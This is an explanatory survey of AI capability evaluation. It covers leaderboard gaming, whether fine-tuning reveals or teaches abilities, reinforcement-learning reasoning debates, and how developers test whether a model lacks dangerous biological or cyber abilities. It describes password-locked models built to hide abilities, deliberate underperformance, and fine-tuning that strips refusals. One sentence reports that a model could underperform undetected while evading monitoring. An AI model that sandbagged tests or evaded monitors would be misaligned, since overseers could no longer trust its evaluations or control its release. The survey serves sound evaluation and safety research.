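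For example, suppose one developer's model is slightly weaker than a rival's. The developer can overtake the rival by preparing its model for the test, so the rival prepares too. Once the rival is safely ahead, the first developer is wasting its money and stops preparing. The rival can then spend less, which makes overtaking it worthwhile again.

If the benchmark's organisers train every model before testing it, extra preparation by one developer should make much less difference. *Leaderboard Incentives* proves that, under mild conditions, this leads to a single equilibrium in which models are ranked by their hidden quality. Two of its three authors also worked on train-before-test. The proof concerns an idealised game, so its practical value depends on whether the shared training cancels out earlier preparation.

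Organisers who can't train the models could instead change how they combine scores. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, calculated how many of a benchmark's datasets a developer would have to train on to reach first place. On an MMLU leaderboard with 22 models and 57 subjects, the median model would need training on 16 subjects if the leaderboard averages the scores. The median rises to 44.5 if it uses the mean win rate, which is the share of rivals a model beats on each subject, averaged across subjects. A very high score on one subject can raise an average score a lot, but it adds no more to the win rate than a score just high enough to beat every rival.

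This remedy needs only the published scores, so it works for closed models too. However, the calculation assumes that training on one subject doesn't improve a model's score on any other. MMLU's subjects share a question format, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that practice with that format can raise scores. So a developer could probably reach first place by training on fewer subjects than the calculation suggests.

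## Whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it

When a model passes a test only after fine-tuning, it may have had the ability already or learned it from the training. The insurance company's model sorted 20 of 100 complaint letters correctly when given only an instruction, and 80 after training on 3,000 sorted letters. These scores fit both explanations. The model may already have been able to tell a billing dispute from a delayed claim and only needed to learn the company's twelve category names, or the training letters may have taught it distinctions it could not make before.

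The answer affects who else could get the same result. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out that people with few resources may be able to bring out an ability a model already has, while teaching it a new one takes more information. A competitor with ten sorted letters might match the company if the model already had the ability, but probably not if the model had to learn it.

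Four signs suggest that a model already had the ability:

1. It needed very little training data.
2. The gain extends to problems unlike the training data.
3. A prompt alone can produce the same gain.
4. A weaker model gains much less from the same training.

All four have counterexamples, so they work better together than alone.

### Models with a deliberately hidden ability

The best way to check such signs is to use models whose hidden abilities are known. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built some in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by fine-tuning capable models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" A tester who doesn't know the password gets only the weak answers.

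The researchers locked models with about 7 billion weights on four main tasks: programming, competition mathematics, explaining mistakes in code, and MMLU. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password by fine-tuning the models on good answers from another source, such as GPT-4.

On the three tasks with long answers, training many times on a single example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred examples. The researchers think this may be because a multiple-choice answer contains less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

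The quality of the examples mattered too. When the researchers trained the locked models on solutions from Llama 7B, a weaker model, they did better than it but often stayed far below their hidden level, no matter how many solutions they trained on.

Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model to answer MMLU questions badly even though each prompt included a correctly answered question. They conclude that few-shot prompting is sometimes not enough to reveal a model's ability, but that fine-tuning on a few examples usually is.

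They also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards correct attempts and needs no example solutions. It recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and code criticism. It did worse in mathematics when the locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, which is so bad at mathematics that the locked model made few correct attempts to reward.

The strong behaviour may have been unusually easy to recover in these models because the researchers had specifically trained it before hiding it. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their results are weaker evidence about ordinary elicitation failures, where nobody hid the ability, than about deliberate hiding. In an ordinary model, good answers may be less prominent among its possible outputs, and recovering them could take much more data.

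How easily a hidden ability can be recovered also depends on how it was hidden. In a toy task, small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later by fine-tuning. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) presents another way of training models with hidden abilities, which makes the abilities harder to recover.

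### How little data the model needed

If a model's programming score rises sharply after it trains on one solved problem, it must already have had most of the ability, because one problem can't teach it to program.

Donoway and colleagues explain how a single example can have such a large effect. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" could reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". It can produce all three, and one example shows which kind of answer the tester wants. More generally, suppose a model is choosing among 1,024 equally likely rules, and only one of them gives "yes" as the answer to a certain question. If the correct answer is "yes", learning it removes 10 bits (log₂ 1,024) of uncertainty about the rule.

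The researchers propose a measure called excess description length (EDL), which estimates how much useful information a model takes in from its training data:

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, and L is the trained model's average loss on new examples. The loss is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer using the model's predictions. A model that gives twelve categories equal probability has a loss of log₂ 12, or about 3.6 bits. Suppose the loss on four successive letters is 3.6, 2.0, 1.0 and 0.7 bits, and L is 0.6 bits. Subtracting L from each loss gives an EDL of 3.0 + 1.4 + 0.4 + 0.1, or 4.9 bits.

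When training brings out an existing ability, the total EDL should be small compared with the improvement, and the EDL per example should fall steadily as the dataset grows. The EDL per example may rise at first if training teaches something new, because the model has to learn several pieces before it can use any of them on new problems.

An experiment by Donoway and colleagues supports this. Teaching a model a relevant skill beforehand, such as multiplication, reduced the information it needed for a later task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The later training then seemed to bring out an ability instead of teaching one. *Bits That Count* also finds that when a model has relevant knowledge, a few bits from one example can unlock much of its best performance.

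A related approach limits how much of the model can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. So few weights have very little room to store a new skill.

However, a quick gain can be misleading. Suppose a model replies to every letter with a summary and scores 0. After fine-tuning on ten examples, it always names the most common category, which covers 20 of the 100 letters. Its score rises to 20, but it still can't sort complaints. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer, so that learning the format affects the score less. That would help with stray wording, but a tester would still have to check whether the model gives every letter the same label.

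A little data can also teach the model something new if the new thing is small. For example, one letter could teach it that the company files drone accidents under "K7", a code it could not have learned before fine-tuning.

A model that needs a lot of fine-tuning data isn't necessarily learning a new ability, either. The locked MMLU models needed hundreds of examples to recover an ability they already had.

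### Whether the gain extends to different problems

If the company trained its model only on car insurance letters and the model became just as good at sorting home insurance letters, the whole improvement would be less likely to have come from the training letters.

Greenblatt and colleagues found this pattern in their locked models. Training on one area or difficulty level of mathematics recovered performance on the others about as well as training on a mixture did. Training on either programming or mathematics also recovered performance on the other, and recovery often spread between domains that had different passwords. Solved programming problems teach little competition mathematics, so training on them must mainly have stopped the model from imitating weak answers.

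People and models can apply newly learned skills to unfamiliar problems. A child who learns long division from twenty exercises can divide numbers that were not in them. Broad improvement after fine-tuning is therefore stronger evidence of an existing ability if the training problems don't teach a method that would work on the test problems.

A narrow gain is also ambiguous. *OMEGA* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model on separate mathematical skills. Accuracy on problems about rotating polygons rose by nearly 70 percentage points from 13 percent, but accuracy on problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero in most settings. This limited transfer may mean that the model learned a new, narrow skill. But at least part of the gain could have come from using an existing method more reliably, since the model had solved 13 percent of the polygon problems before training.

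### Whether a prompt can produce the same gain

A prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so if the right instruction raised the insurance company's score from 20 to 80, that would be strong evidence that the released model could already sort complaints. The exception is a prompt that supplies the ability itself. Greenblatt and colleagues give the example of a prompt containing a French–English dictionary. Success with that prompt would not show that the model already knew how to translate French words.

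Conclusions are harder to draw when every prompt tried fails, since the tester may have missed one that works. Soft prompts, which are trained vectors added to a model's input, partly automate the search.

Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, uses the number of vectors as a measure of how far a model is from a behaviour:

C(M, D, T) = the smallest n for which L(M, D, n) ≤ T

M is the model, D is the data for the task, n is the number of vectors, L is the loss with n vectors, and T is the highest loss the tester will accept. If there is no natural choice of T, the tester can look for the point where adding vectors stops reducing the loss.

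The table gives Nordby's results for a model with 160 million weights. In the second task, the model had to write out a route across a small grid.

| Trained vectors | Loss, repeating one token | Loss, finding a path | Loss, predicting chess moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | 3.80 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 1.08 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 0.0007 | 0.67 | 1.41 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.59 | 1.20 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.61 | 1.01 |
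| 512 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.92 |
| 1,024 | Not tested | Not tested | 0.91 |

Four vectors were enough for the model to repeat a token almost perfectly. Chess predictions kept improving up to about 512 vectors, and even then the model struggled to produce legal moves. A loss of 0.91 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.91), or about 40 percent, for the correct next token. Nordby suggests that the model had no significant hidden ability to play chess, and that the vectors were adapting parts of the model to imitate surface features such as how moves are written.

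Soft prompts could also undo some effects of earlier training. Nordby used them to make the chat version of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, predict ordinary text again. With a soft prompt of 64 vectors, its loss was 2.294, compared with 2.285 for the original pretrained model, also with 64 vectors. A soft prompt could therefore still bring out most of the model's ability to predict text after chat training.

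A long soft prompt is weaker evidence than a short one that the model already had the ability, because it can hold a lot of new information. In Nordby's smallest model, each vector has 512 numbers, so 512 vectors hold about 262,000 numbers. The number of vectors needed also depends on how well the training went. Nordby had one graphics card and stopped most runs before they had fully converged, which may explain why 64 vectors did slightly worse than 16 at finding paths. The models were tiny by today's standards, so the figures illustrate the method but don't show how far a current model is from playing chess.

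### How far a weaker model gets

Another check is to give a weaker model the same training. Suppose the insurance company also uses its 3,000 letters to train a weaker model than the original. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| Model | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| Weak model, first outcome | 5 | 75 | 70 |
| Weak model, second outcome | 5 | 15 | 10 |

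In the first outcome, the weak model starts with much less and ends up almost as good as the strong one, so the letters seem to contain nearly everything a model needs to learn the task. In the second, training on the same letters raises the weak model's score by only 10 points. The strong model's earlier training must then account for most of its gain, either because it gave the model the ability or because it prepared the model to learn quickly.

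*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* reports a real case that resembles the second outcome. Researchers fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on just 29 reasoning examples written by DeepSeek-R1. The version with 32 billion weights improved substantially at reasoning, but the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion improved little or got worse.

A larger model has more weights to train and can store more of what it sees, but this doesn't explain the result. When the researchers trained only a very small adapter on the 32-billion-weight model, with 0.03 percent as many trainable weights, the model still improved considerably. However, the larger model may have been better at learning something new from a few examples.

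The first outcome can also mislead. With twelve categories, random guessing would get about 8 letters in 100 right, so a weak model that scores 5 may often be failing to name a category at all. If it could already sort many of the letters but wasn't following the instruction, its rise to 75 would overstate how much it learned from fine-tuning.

A tester should therefore read the weak model's first answers and, if possible, choose a weak model that differs from the strong one mainly in its earlier training. An early checkpoint of the strong model would be better than a much smaller model. Two copies that differ only in whether they had learned the relevant skill would be best, as in the multiplication experiment that Donoway and colleagues describe.

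An intermediate result is harder to interpret. If the weak model gained 40 points, going from 5 to 45, that would not show that the strong model learned exactly 40 of its 60 points from the letters, because the two models may learn different things from the same data.

### Predicting later models by fine-tuning earlier ones

Fine-tuning can raise a weak model's score to the level a stronger model reaches with a few examples in its prompt. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* to predict when future models would start to beat chance on a few-shot test.

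They measured how far along a model was by its pretraining loss, which falls as it gets better at predicting text. On each benchmark, scores stay near chance until the loss drops to some threshold, E, and then start to rise. Fine-tuning moves this threshold towards weaker models, and more data moves it further. The researchers described the relationship with this equation:

E(D) = k · (log D)^α + C

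D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and k, α and C are values fitted to the results. To predict the threshold for a few-shot test, the researchers set D to the number of examples in the prompt.

Suppose scores start to rise at a loss of 2.1 after fine-tuning on 6,000 examples, at 2.0 after 600, and at 1.9 after 60. Each tenfold cut in data lowers this threshold by 0.1, so with six examples it should be about 1.8. A developer whose best model has a loss of 1.85 could then predict that few-shot scores will begin to rise once further pretraining lowers the loss to about 1.8.

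The researchers tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of openly available models. They fitted the equation to checkpoints with 3 billion weights and compared its predictions with results from models with 7 and 13 billion. On MMLU and GSM8K, they could predict the threshold from models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. On two other benchmarks, CommonsenseQA and CoLA, they needed models trained with about half the compute.

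They also applied the method to APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. Llama 2, with 70 billion weights, solved 0.16 percent of the problems. The method predicted that scores would start to rise in a version with about 325 billion weights, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody has been able to check this prediction because Meta did not release a Llama 2 model of that size.

These results show that success after fine-tuning can be an early sign of what later models will do without it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a similar shift when they trained older models on multiple-choice questions. But even when the prediction is accurate, the small model may not have had the ability before fine-tuning. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning brings out a hidden ability or speeds up a change that more pretraining would have caused anyway.

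### The dispute over reinforcement learning

Researchers who study how models learn to reason also disagree about whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it. Developers often train models to reason using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. The model learns from its own attempts, so it isn't obvious where a new ability would come from.

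In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. If the training had taught a model to solve new kinds of problem, the trained model should have stayed ahead of the original even when both had many attempts.

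The original models caught up with the trained ones and then overtook them, usually after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The trend was the same in programming and visual reasoning.

Training can raise a model's success rate on single attempts while lowering its chance of solving a problem in many attempts. In an invented example, a model solves problem A in 10 percent of its attempts and problem B in 2 percent before training. Afterwards, it solves A in 90 percent and never solves B. With one attempt at each problem, its average success rate rises from 6 to 45 percent. With 128 attempts at each, the original model almost certainly solves A and has a 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, or 92 percent, chance of solving B, so its average is 96 percent. The trained model's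 average is only 50 percent because it never solves B.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the training methods of the time mostly made existing solutions more likely. As further evidence, they found that the original model already assigned a high probability to the trained model's solutions to two competition problems. By contrast, a model trained on solutions from a stronger model stayed well ahead of its base model at every number of attempts tested. This fits the earlier finding that equal preparation nearly closed the gap among most Qwen2.5-Math variants but not for DeepSeek-R1-Distill.

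With so many attempts, a model could get some answers right by guessing. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the original model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems in GSM8K and for 5 of 6 in AIME, not counting one unclear case. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

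*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same crossover on a newer model, Qwen3-14B, where reinforcement learning raised the pass@1 score by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 percent.

#### Learning to combine skills

The strongest replies concern problems that require a model to combine skills it already has. In an experiment that Qu (2026) describes in *Primitives and Paths*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) taught a model separate functions, f and g, but withheld combinations such as f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning then taught the model to combine the functions, and it could apply this skill in new settings.

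Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found something similar with Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. Given 3, 5 and 7, the solver could reach 26 with 3 × 7 + 5. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on, including some whose solutions had an unfamiliar structure.

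*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a model to write programs that simulate moving objects. On some unseen combinations of skills, such as simulating a box that both rotates and moves, its success rate rose from near zero to between 60 and 70 percent. The rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different kind of motion. The training seems to have extended the model's ability to combine familiar skills without teaching it the new skills those problems required.

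*Select and Improve* (2026) complicates this conclusion. In its experiments, reinforcement learning helped a model solve problems with three to five parts only if earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part problems. Without those, the model didn't improve, even though it could do each part separately. The paper acknowledges that this finding is in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues.

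Qu offers an explanation based on two measurements taken before training: whether the model can carry out each step separately, and whether it ever produces a complete solution in a feasible number of attempts. Reinforcement learning makes complete solutions more frequent if the model can do both, but there may be nothing to reward if it can do the steps and never combines them. Qu tested this on three small models with artificial tasks. Some models that had mastered every step failed to improve. A modest number of worked examples of combining the steps led to occasional successes, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains.

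Whether training can reinforce a rare ability depends partly on how many attempts the model makes. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts and makes eight attempts at each of 2,000 training problems. It should solve about 16 of them, and training can reinforce those solutions. If it succeeds only once in a million attempts, it will probably solve none, so the training run is unlikely to help even though the success rate is above zero.

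#### Different starting points and tasks

Earlier training can also change the result of reinforcement learning. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models partway through pretraining. When the researchers first fine-tuned a model on example solutions, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32, much as Yue and colleagues would expect. Without that fine-tuning, it raised both. However, 32 attempts is a much less demanding check than the hundreds that Yue and colleagues used, so the original model might still have caught up with more attempts.

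*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) studied models that search for information with tools over several steps. The trained model's lead widened as the number of attempts grew, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues had found in mathematics. The trained model improved mostly by using the retrieved information better, rather than by searching for different things. Yue and colleagues had suggested that interacting with an environment over several turns might overcome the limits they observed.

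*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used guidance from a teacher on a small number of problems that the model had been failing every time. This improved pass@256 more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning did. Since some of the new reasoning came from the teacher, the result is weaker evidence that a model can discover new abilities through its own practice.

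Yue and colleagues make a good case that much of the improvement in the models they tested came from greater reliability. The replies show that reinforcement learning can do more than improve reliability, especially when a model can build new solutions from skills it already has. None of these experiments shows that reinforcement learning can teach a skill when the model lacks its basic steps.

### Why there is no sharp line

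Fine-tuning clearly reveals an ability that a model was trained to hide behind a password, and it clearly teaches an invented filing code, which the model couldn't have known before. But most of the measurements vary continuously. A model may need one example or a thousand, and it may solve a problem once in ten attempts or once in a million. Qu therefore treats the different effects of reinforcement learning as regions on a continuous scale, with boundaries that depend on the training method and the number of attempts.

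A gain can also have several causes. The insurance company's model probably learned to read letters in pretraining, but it may have learned from the 3,000 examples that this company files complaints about late repairs under "claims" rather than "service". Part of the rise from 20 to 80 would then come from an ability the model already had, and part from what fine-tuning taught it.

The company could learn more by training separate copies of the model on 10, 100, 1,000 and 3,000 letters and testing each on the same new letters. If 10 letters were enough to reach a score of 70, a competitor with very little data could probably do almost as well. If the score rose only after 1,000, the competitor would need far more letters or a better way of using them, whether or not the original model had a hidden ability to sort complaints.

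## When a low score shows that a model lacks a dangerous ability

Before releasing a model, a developer may have to argue that it can't do something, such as give an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon. The main evidence is usually a low score on tests of related skills. But a failed test can also mean that the testers didn't bring out the model's best performance, an error that the UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* aims to prevent. The argument from a low score to safety has three premises:

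1. The best score anyone obtained is below the level at which the model would be dangerous.
2. The testers' elicitation was at least as strong as that of any plausible user, thief or later developer.
3. The test represents the harmful task, so a model that could do the harm would have scored higher.

If any of these is false, the model could be dangerous despite its low score.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

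OpenAI relied on this kind of argument when it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company first tried to make the larger model as dangerous as it could.

Developers of earlier open models mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. Refusal rates show little about what a determined person could do with a model, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune the refusals away. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released version of gpt-oss scored about 0 percent because it always refused. After fine-tuning, it scored above the experts' baseline of roughly 20 percent. A developer also can't recall a model people have already downloaded. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore says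 that testing before an open release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning.

The researchers imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to train a comparable model from scratch. They played the attacker's role, using OpenAI's most effective training methods. They trained the model to stop refusing, then trained it further for biology and for cybersecurity, and gave it tools such as a web browser. OpenAI did not release the resulting models.

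The main comparison was with o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", a danger level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average.

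In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference. Scores on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, every model scored 0 percent unless it got hints. The researchers tried several other elicitation methods, and none added more than four percentage points.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing. Neither helped much in cybersecurity, where the original model had never refused a test and browsing rarely turned up anything useful. Many of the remaining failures were general, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively for this kind of work, so it is not surprising that further specialised training added little.

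OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached the High level in either area. The company also considered how much the release would add to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, some other open model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune those other models, so the comparison probably makes gpt-oss look like a bigger step than it was. But they warn that judging each model only by the risk it adds could allow a series of small steps to reach a dangerous level.

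### Whether the score is below the danger mark

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed OpenAI's methods under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine. METR lists eight as implemented and considers another, to publish clear criteria for the High level, only partly addressed.

OpenAI told METR that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them. Outsiders can see that gpt-oss mostly scored below o3, but they can't check whether o3 was safely below the thresholds. This matters because o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests finding errors in laboratory protocols, so that result was especially important. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated performance, and OpenAI corrected it and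 retested all the models.

OpenAI describes its decision as holistic and says it also considers possible attacks and available safeguards. It makes sense not to rely on a single cut-off, since any one test can be faulty. But if outsiders don't know the criteria in advance, they can't tell whether the company changed them after seeing the scores. METR accepts that fixed thresholds are hard to maintain as new tests appear, and suggests that developers share updated ones with the public or outside reviewers before each evaluation.

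Chance can also put a score on the wrong side of a published mark. In an example protocol for testing whether models can do dangerous tasks on their own, METR (2024) recommends checking that the whole confidence interval is below the mark. Suppose the mark is 50 percent and a model passes 16 of 40 tasks. Its score is 40 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval is about 25 to 55 percent, so the testers can't confidently say the model is below the mark. If it passed 64 of 160 tasks, its score would still be 40 percent, but the interval would be about 32 to 48 percent, which is entirely below the mark. METR advises testers who can't rule out that a model has reached the mark to run the tasks again or treat the model as having reached it.

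### Whose efforts the testers have to match

Testers who try to get a dangerous performance out of a model are standing in for the people who might misuse it. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, compares a team of 100 full-time contractors with terrorists acting alone. The team probably has more people and more skill than all such terrorists combined, so if it can't get the dangerous performance out of the model, they probably can't either.

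The same team would be a poor substitute for a government or a large company. In the gpt-oss review, METR was not asked to consider anyone with more resources than OpenAI's imagined attacker. METR's example is a biology start-up that substantially retrains the model and publishes the new weights for others to build on. Wallace and colleagues also say a real attacker could do better than they did, because they used fairly little training data and simple scaffolds, and did not try further pretraining on the biological material that OpenAI had removed from the original data.

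An attacker may also be able to make more attempts than the testers did. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional hacking challenges at least once. A well-funded group working in private may be able to make that many attempts, but needing so many would probably deter someone trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

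Later improvements are harder to allow for, because researchers keep finding better scaffolds and training methods. Redwood Research doubts that any group of testers could stand in for the whole research community. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat its tests as methods improve and restrict the model if it becomes dangerous. It can also retest a model that people have downloaded, but it can't recall the copies. Tests done before an open model's release therefore have to allow for future methods.

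Fine-tuning can matter for a closed model too. In guidelines that accompany its protocol, METR (2024) points out that someone could steal the weights, and that the developer's own staff can modify the model. Even if the weights are secure, thousands of users may find prompts and tools that the testers didn't try. Outside evaluators may also worry that a developer has adjusted a model to fail a test's particular tasks. If they try to improve the model's score themselves, such an adjustment is harder to hide.

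### Helpful-only prompting and task-specific fine-tuning

According to Redwood Research, the two main ways to bring out a dangerous ability are to prompt a helpful-only model and to fine-tune a model for the specific task. Prompting a helpful-only model is still a prompt-only evaluation, because the training that removes the model's refusals does not train it for the test.

| | Prompting a helpful-only model | Fine-tuning for the specific ability |
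|---|---|---|
| Main advantage | One model can take many different tests | Can remove habits that general training has missed |
| What the tester must assume about habits that lower scores | The tester has thought of the likely ones, helpful-only training has removed most of them, and the rest are unlikely | They also appear on the training tasks, the training penalises them, and the penalty removes them |
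| What it can miss | A habit that appears only on the tested task | An ability that the training can't bring out |

For example, a model might avoid dangerous tasks even after helpful-only training, in which its developer trains it to follow every instruction. Including some dangerous tasks in that training would probably fix this, because the model would show the habit during training, which could then remove it. If the habit appears only on the tested task, helpful-only training might not remove it, and fine-tuning on similar tasks is the better method.

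But fine-tuning can also fail, for example when there are too few tasks. If a tester has ten tasks and uses five for training, something may hold the model back on just one of the other five, and the training would never correct it. Training tasks that are nearly identical to the test tasks may teach the model an ability it didn't have, but if they are very different, whatever lowers the test score may not appear in training.

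Fine-tuning often uses people's solutions as examples, and these may not suit the model. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents called the scoring function about eight times as often as the human participants did. A model trained to copy people might do worse than one using its own approach. Reinforcement learning lets a model find its own methods, but there may be too many possibilities to search. It also needs a way to recognise good answers, which becomes harder as models become better than people at more tasks.

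Some abilities may be hard to bring out with any training. Redwood Research imagines a model that keeps learning from its work over a month by updating an internal memory. The model might have developed this ability by practicing learning over periods of a few days. Training on month-long tasks might not bring the ability out, even though the model could show it in use.

A model may also underperform deliberately. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could do this without detection when OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring.

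Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". Testers can check their methods on models with a deliberately hidden ability, as Greenblatt and colleagues did with models trained to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password. This check shows only whether a method can recover performance that someone has already seen. If no one has seen a model's best performance, testers have nothing to compare the recovered performance with.

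For gpt-oss, the choice of method probably made little difference. A helpful-only version with a web browser would have shown most of the gain in biology, and specialised training hardly improved the cybersecurity scores. Testers could not have known this without trying both methods, and it may not be true of a model with less general training.

### Whether the test represents the harm

For legal and ethical reasons, testers can't ask a model to carry out a real attack. Most of OpenAI's biology tests for gpt-oss were harmless substitutes that measured skills an attacker would need, such as working out why an experiment had gone wrong. A model's failure on one of these tests is good evidence of safety only if an attacker would depend on the model for that skill. A trained biologist might spot the errors in a protocol without help and use the model for something else. A low score that is reassuring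 about novices may therefore be weak evidence about experts.

Failing an easy test is stronger evidence that a model lacks an ability than failing a hard one. OpenAI's simulated networks were simpler than a real company's systems, so a model that couldn't get through them without hints would probably struggle with real ones. Wallace and colleagues treat poor performance on these networks as a strong sign that a model lacks important skills, but they don't treat good performance as proof that it has reached the High capability level.

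A test can also measure the wrong kind of danger. METR's 2024 protocol concerns systems that can carry out harmful tasks without people doing the difficult parts. METR says the protocol would not catch a model that can't act on its own but gives good advice to someone planning to cause a pandemic. A low score on such a test is evidence that a model can't carry out harmful tasks autonomously, but the model might still be able to help a human attacker.

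### METR's elicitation guidelines

METR's 2024 guidelines are meant to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without doing all of that work. Testers first give the model basic fine-tuning to follow instructions and use tools, if it hasn't had it already, and the best scaffold available. They improve the set-up on development tasks, then run the model on separate test tasks and read the transcripts to find out why it failed.

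The guidelines sort the failures into three kinds:

| Kind of failure | Example | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The model refuses, or a bug cuts off its instructions | Fixes the problem and reruns the task, or counts it as a success |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea | Tries to improve this on the development tasks, but leaves failures on the test tasks as they are |
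| Trade-off | The model checks its work so carefully that it runs out of time | Either corrects it during the test or tries to train it away beforehand |

Suppose a model passes 30 of 100 tasks, refuses 10, and fails 5 because of a bug. If the tester counts the refusals and the bug failures as successes, the score is 45 percent. This probably overstates what the model can do, since it might have failed some of those tasks anyway. But a tester trying to show that a model is safe should prefer overestimating its abilities to underestimating them.

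Testers have to rely partly on judgement to decide whether a failure is spurious. Under METR's guidelines, a spurious failure should be easy to fix with a small amount of training or a better scaffold, and the same fix should work on nearly all other tasks. A fix that helps on one task but causes problems on others suggests a trade-off. METR acknowledges that testers can mistake a real limitation for a spurious failure, or the reverse, and that some easily fixed limitations may never show up as a specific failure.

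At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. METR would ideally have another team check this by trying to improve the score. When METR published the guidelines, it had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and it described its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

### How large a safety margin should be

If testers can't rule out later improvements, they can leave a safety margin between the measured score and the danger mark. METR's 2024 protocol gives one way to do this. It sorts tasks into seven levels by how long they take a person, each level covering times four times as long as the one before. The model's success rates at all the levels add up to L, and the protocol converts this into a task length, H, in hours:

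H = 4^L / 60

In one of METR's examples, a model succeeds on all tasks at the lowest level, on 94, 80, 50 and 10 percent at the next four, and on none above that. L is then 1 + 0.94 + 0.8 + 0.5 + 0.1, or 3.34, and H is about 1.7 hours. If the danger mark is 3 hours, the model is well below it, but further elicitation that raised L by 0.5 would double H to 3.4 hours. A developer that expects this much improvement should treat the model as if it had already reached the mark.

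To find out how much improvement to expect, METR tested several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering difficult questions. With a basic scaffold, the base model succeeded 5 percent of the time. A June 2023 version with OpenAI's post-training succeeded 30 percent of the time. METR puts the gain from post-training at 26 percentage points (the rounded scores differ by 25), about as much as it got from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4.

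METR then worked hard to improve the prompts, tools and scaffold. It also fine-tuned a second copy of the model to choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. Together these changes raised the score from 30 to 38 percent, but the gain was not statistically significant.

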